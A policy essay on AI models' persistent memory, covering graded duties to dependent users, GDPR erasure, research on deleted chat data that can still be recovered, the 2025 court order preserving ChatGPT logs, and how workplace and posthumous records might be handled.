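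The objection applies more strongly to some guarantees than to others. A promise that a companion will never change encourages people to stay, while notice and a complete copy make it easier for them to leave. An annual reminder to open that copy would also show users how much they have shared. A promise would do the most harm if people relied on it and the provider then withdrew it.

JCOTS draws the lesson from social media that companies' voluntary commitments did little to address harms. Anthropic's record on notice is better than that comparison suggests, but a company can rewrite a policy page whenever it likes, which is a reason to put guarantees in contracts or law.

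### Whether duties should rise with reliance

In an invented case, a man with a brain injury lives alone and uses an assistant to keep track of which carer comes on which day, what each has agreed to do, and how he likes to be helped when he is confused. He is very vulnerable by the earlier test of harmful dependence, because he may be unable to recover the information himself or even notice that it is gone. A two-day outage that would annoy the translator could put him in danger.

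Sixty days' notice would do little for a user who depends on the assistant's memory if a fault erased it overnight. That user needs the provider to restore the memory within hours, a second person to receive every warning, and an up-to-date copy of the memory that can be used without the assistant. These duties cost more, so it makes sense to reserve them for people who need them.

There seems to be no good evidence on how often people in his position rely on persistent memory, or what happens to them when it fails. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals and other regulated organisations, where continuity conflicts with privacy. OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. If an organisation turns it on, staff should not enter patients' health information, because the feature falls outside the agreement that US health privacy law requires for handling such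 data. This precaution is sensible, but it keeps the company's most capable memory away from the details that matter most in care. The healthcare example is also of little use for understanding the situation of a disabled person using an ordinary account at home.

Providers would need a way to know who relies on them without monitoring everyone. Basing stronger duties on how a company markets its product would be simpler, and fair to companies that invite reliance by selling assistants for care. But those duties would not cover the man with the brain injury if he used ChatGPT. JCOTS faced the same problem with companionship, and concluded that policy should not distinguish products sold as companions from general chatbots that people use as companions.

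General-purpose assistants could let users declare that they depend on the assistant's memory, without naming a diagnosis. The provider would then restore lost memory faster for these users and send warnings to a person they had chosen. Some people would declare dependence without much need, which would raise the cost, and others who needed the protection would never find the setting. Care organisations could help by asking about assistants when they plan someone's support, as they might ask about a hearing aid or a stairlift.

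They could also test the arrangement by switching off the assistant's memory for a morning while a carer stayed with the man and noted what went wrong. Anything he couldn't safely do without that memory should go on a sheet of paper by the door.

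## The right to have an assistant forget

A guarantee that an assistant's memory will stay intact also preserves what a user wants it to forget. A student tells her assistant that she is hopeless with numbers, and three years later, when she works in accounting, it still explains percentages to her. A 17-year-old gets answers shaped by what he typed about himself at 13. A woman is planning to leave a violent partner who knows her password, and he could read on the assistant's memory page about the flat she has been to see.

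Some entries were never true. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026) imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend who loves sponge cake. The software wrongly infers that the user can eat gluten again, which affects later recommendations. European and Californian law gives people a right to have such errors corrected. The woman needs the entry about the flat erased because it is accurate, so correction wouldn't help her.

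### What erasure has to remove

Erasure means removing personal data and whatever the software derived from it. Deleting one remark rarely achieves this. Even if a user deletes the saved memory and her own words in the transcript, the assistant's replies may still repeat or imply what she said, and a profile inferred earlier may contain it in another form.

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, demonstrated the problem in three products. ChatGPT mentioned a fact again right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Copilot said it would not retain a fact the user had removed from the saved memories, but the fact came back because it was still in the chat history. Gemini let the user delete individual messages, but its replies to them still revealed the information. These are single demonstrations and don't show how often deletion fails.

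Ohrimenko proposes a strict definition of deleting a message *m*:

$$H' = H \setminus \mathrm{Dep}(m)$$

*H* is the whole history and *H′* is what remains after the deletion. Dep(*m*) contains *m*, every reply the model wrote with *m* in its context window, every reply it wrote with one of those replies in the window, and so on. If the translator deletes her remark about her father's stroke, the reply in which the assistant suggested rehabilitation clinics must be deleted too.

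This definition doesn't cover what she says herself in later messages. She might ask which bus stops at the neurological clinic, and a week later how to fit a bath rail for a man who can use only one arm. Neither question descends from the deleted remark, but together they reveal it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, therefore define forgetting by what a reader could still work out:

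$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

*X* is the set of deleted messages, *D* is the set of messages that state the secret, and 𝒮 is the set of all the smallest combinations of other messages that imply it. *X* must include every message in *D* and at least one from each combination in 𝒮. This is closer to what the user wants, but someone has to find the combinations first.

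### What the 2026 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues wrote 456 secrets into 15 fictional histories averaging 2,893 messages each. About eight messages hinted at each secret without stating it. After a deletion, the researchers first questioned the assistant normally, so it had to search for the information itself. They then gave the same model every surviving record related to the secret.

| What the researchers deleted | Secrets recovered through the assistant's own search | Secrets recovered from all the connected records |
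|---|---|---|
| The messages that stated the secret | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| Those and ten more, chosen by a language model | 4–33% | 39–76% |

The ranges cover 20 combinations of memory design and model. In one case, the user asked the assistant to forget that her company had hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. Other messages established who had been hired, who owned the firm and who was married to whom. The software looked for messages that resembled her request, but most of these messages did not. Deleting about three well-chosen messages would have been enough for the average secret. In a subset of the tests, recovery fell by a further 12.5 to 23.9 points when the software considered 60 candidates instead of 20.

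The right-hand column is a severe test, because the researchers knew which records to hand over and a snooping partner wouldn't. They also designed the secrets to leave a trail, so the figures don't measure how often real remarks leave one. But the gap between the columns suggests that asking the assistant what it knows is not a reliable way to check a deletion, and better search methods could later find information that current ones miss.

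To rule out correct guesses, *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of assistants, one that had received an invented code and one that had not. The researchers deleted the original message but left a summary made from it. A single question then recovered 68% of the codes in one set of 200 and 64% in another, while the assistants that had never received the codes produced none. In a further experiment, the code survived only as three parts in separate records, with a public rule for joining them. Three small models still rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases.

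Saleh and colleagues also found that an audit can miss a leak. In one test the scoring software recorded no recoveries, although 77 of one model's 104 replies contained the code. The model had put it in a part of the reply that the software didn't read.

### Repairs and their limits

Telling a model to forget is the least effective remedy. Ohrimenko told two memory-equipped models facts about 100 invented people, asked them to remove one fact about each person, and then asked about that fact. The models still answered correctly 96% and 98.5% of the time. In a test with longer facts, one model's accuracy rose from 89% to 95% after the removal requests, possibly because each request repeated the fact it was meant to remove.

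A better method is to record which messages went into each reply or summary, then delete everything derived from the unwanted message. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, does this. It cut correct answers about the deleted facts to 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% for models without any memory, and kept the other facts almost perfectly. In a smaller test, deleting everything that resembled the request had to remove so much to match DeLLM's forgetting that accuracy on the facts worth keeping fell to about 26%. When Saleh and colleagues removed every summary that drew on the deleted message, and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records where possible, recovery of the deleted information fell to zero.

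Both results depend on a complete record of what came from what, which an assistant with two years of old summaries may not have. If every reply draws on the previous exchange, deleting one message means deleting everything after it, so DeLLM gives the model at most five relevant past messages. This limit lowered accuracy on questions about ordinary conversations from 84% to 79% with one model and from 76% to 69% with the other. On a larger collection of facts, DeLLM did better than a model that was given everything. Ohrimenko suggests showing users the full list of messages due for deletion and asking them to confirm it, which would at least let the translator keep a client rule from the same message that mentioned her father's stroke.

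In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) tried to delete an exchange by editing the numerical memory a model computes as it reads a conversation. The model disclosed the deleted answer in 15 of 96 test histories after the edit, compared with 54 when it was told to forget. It also disclosed the answer in 13 when Ramesh rebuilt the memory from a conversation that had never included the exchange, so some of the answers could be guessed or were implied elsewhere. However, the edit was no faster than rebuilding, and it left traces. For each of 16 records, a statistical attack could detect better than chance whether the record had once been there. An abusive partner might therefore learn that something had been deleted, though not what it was.

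This research is young. According to the survey *Always-On Agents*, work on forgetting has dealt almost entirely with data inside a model's parameters, not with an assistant's stored memory. Another survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), compares three direct tests on AI agents that measured different things.

### Article 17 and its exceptions

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, also called the "right to be forgotten". A person can require a company to erase her personal data without undue delay if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that she has withdrawn. People can also require the erasure of data that online services collected from them as children, even after they become adults.

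Unlike the right to portability, this right covers the inferred profile, so the translator can demand its erasure if one of the grounds applies. Article 17 doesn't say how thoroughly a company must search for messages that hint at the stroke. Any remaining message that reveals it is still personal data, but the company has to find the message before it can erase it.

The right also has exceptions. Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, the Irish regulator's guide, lists cases where a company needs the data for:

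- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation or an official task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics
- legal claims

Companies struggle to erase personal data even from ordinary databases. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) calls erasure one of the most frequently exercised GDPR rights, and its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reviews how companies and public bodies handle it. The review covered 764 organisations and involved 32 authorities, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose*. MLex's *Challenges to GDPR's right to erasure implementation identified by EU data watchdogs* (2026) lists problems the review found, including missing internal procedures, ineffective anonymisation, data left in backups and uncertainty over the exceptions. Providers of AI assistants also have to deal with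 a profile that keeps changing and thousands of replies that may repeat what the user said.

### The court order that kept deleted chats

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from her account at once, and OpenAI normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. For several months in 2025, a US court stopped the company from removing deleted conversations from its systems.

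The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In January 2025 the court refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. In its later answers, OpenAI didn't say whether it would. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it.

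OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers' use of OpenAI's models. It didn't cover Enterprise or Edu customers, so the users with the least bargaining power lost the most. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but Judge Sidney Stein rejected its challenge in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may have done so, but the order also preserved the chats of people who had deleted a diagnosis or an address.

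OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the two sides had negotiated. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever their users were. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data and that it was not sharing the data with anyone at that time.

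The dispute continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for acting in "bad faith", as Ray (2026) reported in *NY Times and Other Publishers Accuse OpenAI of Obstructing Evidence, Seek Sanctions*. They accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs, among other things, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company in this position can face complaints whether it keeps a chat or deletes it.

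It is unclear whether Article 17 would have entitled a European user to deletion. Its exception for legal obligations covers duties under EU or member-state law, not an American order, but OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims. In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. If companies do this, later orders could be much narrower than this one. Courts may also issue them more readily, since companies could no longer argue that they can't comply.

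The order also shows why a provider should promise separately to stop the assistant from using a memory and to delete it. Ohrimenko's definition allows a provider to make a message unavailable to the model without deleting it from storage. That would stop the assistant from mentioning the stroke, but a court could still demand the record. A provider should tell the user when the assistant has stopped using a memory, when the company has deleted it, and whether a legal order is delaying deletion.

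### Deleting in distress

The translator's father dies, and that night she deletes every chat about his illness. A week later she wants them back because they contain what the doctors told her and some of the last things he said. Deleting them instantly and completely would have respected her instruction but hurt her badly.

She could choose a recovery period in advance, when she is calm. If she chose 14 days, the assistant would stop using the chats at once, and the provider would lock them immediately, then destroy them on the fifteenth day unless she asked for them back. Providers need not keep data longer than they do now, since OpenAI already allows itself up to 30 days to delete it. But the chats would no longer be destroyed immediately, and a court order that arrived during those two weeks could preserve them for much longer.

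Recovery is harder to design for the woman with the violent partner, because if he can open her account, he can also restore what she deleted, and a version history would show him what she removed. But he might also delete her record of his threats, and then she would need the recovery period. Restoring should therefore require a code that she keeps outside the account, and the account should not list recently deleted items. If she loses the code, she won't be able to recover the record. She should also be able to choose no recovery period at all, though anyone who does so gives up protection against deletions they later regret.

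### A record about someone else

While he was alive, the father might have objected to his daughter's assistant knowing about his stroke. The information is as much his as hers. But she used it to plan her working week, and she can hardly describe her own life without mentioning him. A rule that let him have it erased on request would also let a violent man erase what his partner had told an assistant about his threats.

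A fair rule would let the user keep and use what she wrote, but bar the provider from using it to profile the other person, train a model or answer anyone else's questions. The father would have to ask his daughter, not the company, to delete the chats themselves, so he would give up control over her copy and have to trust her. The provider would lose some training data, but it would not have to search millions of private conversations for his name, which would invade many people's privacy to protect his.

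If the user publishes the information or shares it with a group through a common assistant, the argument based on her private life no longer holds, and the other person's request that the assistant forget it should carry more weight.

### A workplace assistant

The Hamburg law firm hires the translator, and she works with its AI assistant for two years before leaving. The firm wants to keep the glossary and the reasons for its terms because her successor will need them. She wants the assistant to forget her father's illness and its own description of how she works.

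At present, employers usually have more control than employees over what a workplace assistant forgets. On ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators decide how long to keep conversations, whereas on the Team plan (as OpenAI described it in 2025) each user decided for herself. Article 17 of the GDPR may give an employee in Europe the right to have her employer delete her data, but the employer can refuse if it needs the records for a legal duty or a lawsuit.

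The two interests mostly concern different entries, so the assistant could store the two kinds separately from the first day. Client rules, terms and reasons would belong to the firm. Personal circumstances and the profile of her working style would belong to her, and she could take a copy before the firm erased them. During her last month, she could remove private details from the doubtful entries before a manager saw them, and the two could then sort the rest. For example, "No deadlines on Tuesdays" would be removed, but the firm would keep "the client's American parent company objects to *managing director*".

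The firm loses some of the knowledge that helped her work quickly, and she loses a glossary she built. The experiments suggest that work records could still reveal her father's illness after the separation, so the firm should also promise not to use the remaining records to draw conclusions about her.

### After a user's death

When Lulu dies, her husband Rudy needs to know where she kept the insurance papers. If she had told her assistant, it could spare him weeks of searching, but it might also tell him what she had said about their marriage.

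The GDPR doesn't protect the data of dead people, though EU member states can make their own rules. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a dead 15-year-old could have access to her Facebook account, because her contract with the company had passed to them as her heirs. The same reasoning could give a family every conversation a dead relative had with an assistant. People often tell an assistant things they would not put in a message to a friend, so full access is a poor default.

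Lulu should be able to name a person in advance and choose which subjects that person may see. If she has made no choice, the provider could lock the account for a year and give whoever is legally settling her affairs only practical information, such as insurance, bills and the location of documents. It would then erase the rest. Rudy would receive text, not an assistant that could answer questions about her.

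Under this default, he would lose conversations that might have comforted him, and the software might misfile a confession under "insurance". The year's delay gives him time to find out what he needs, since a bereaved person notices the gaps one at a time. During that year, though, the provider would store secrets that Lulu may have meant to delete.
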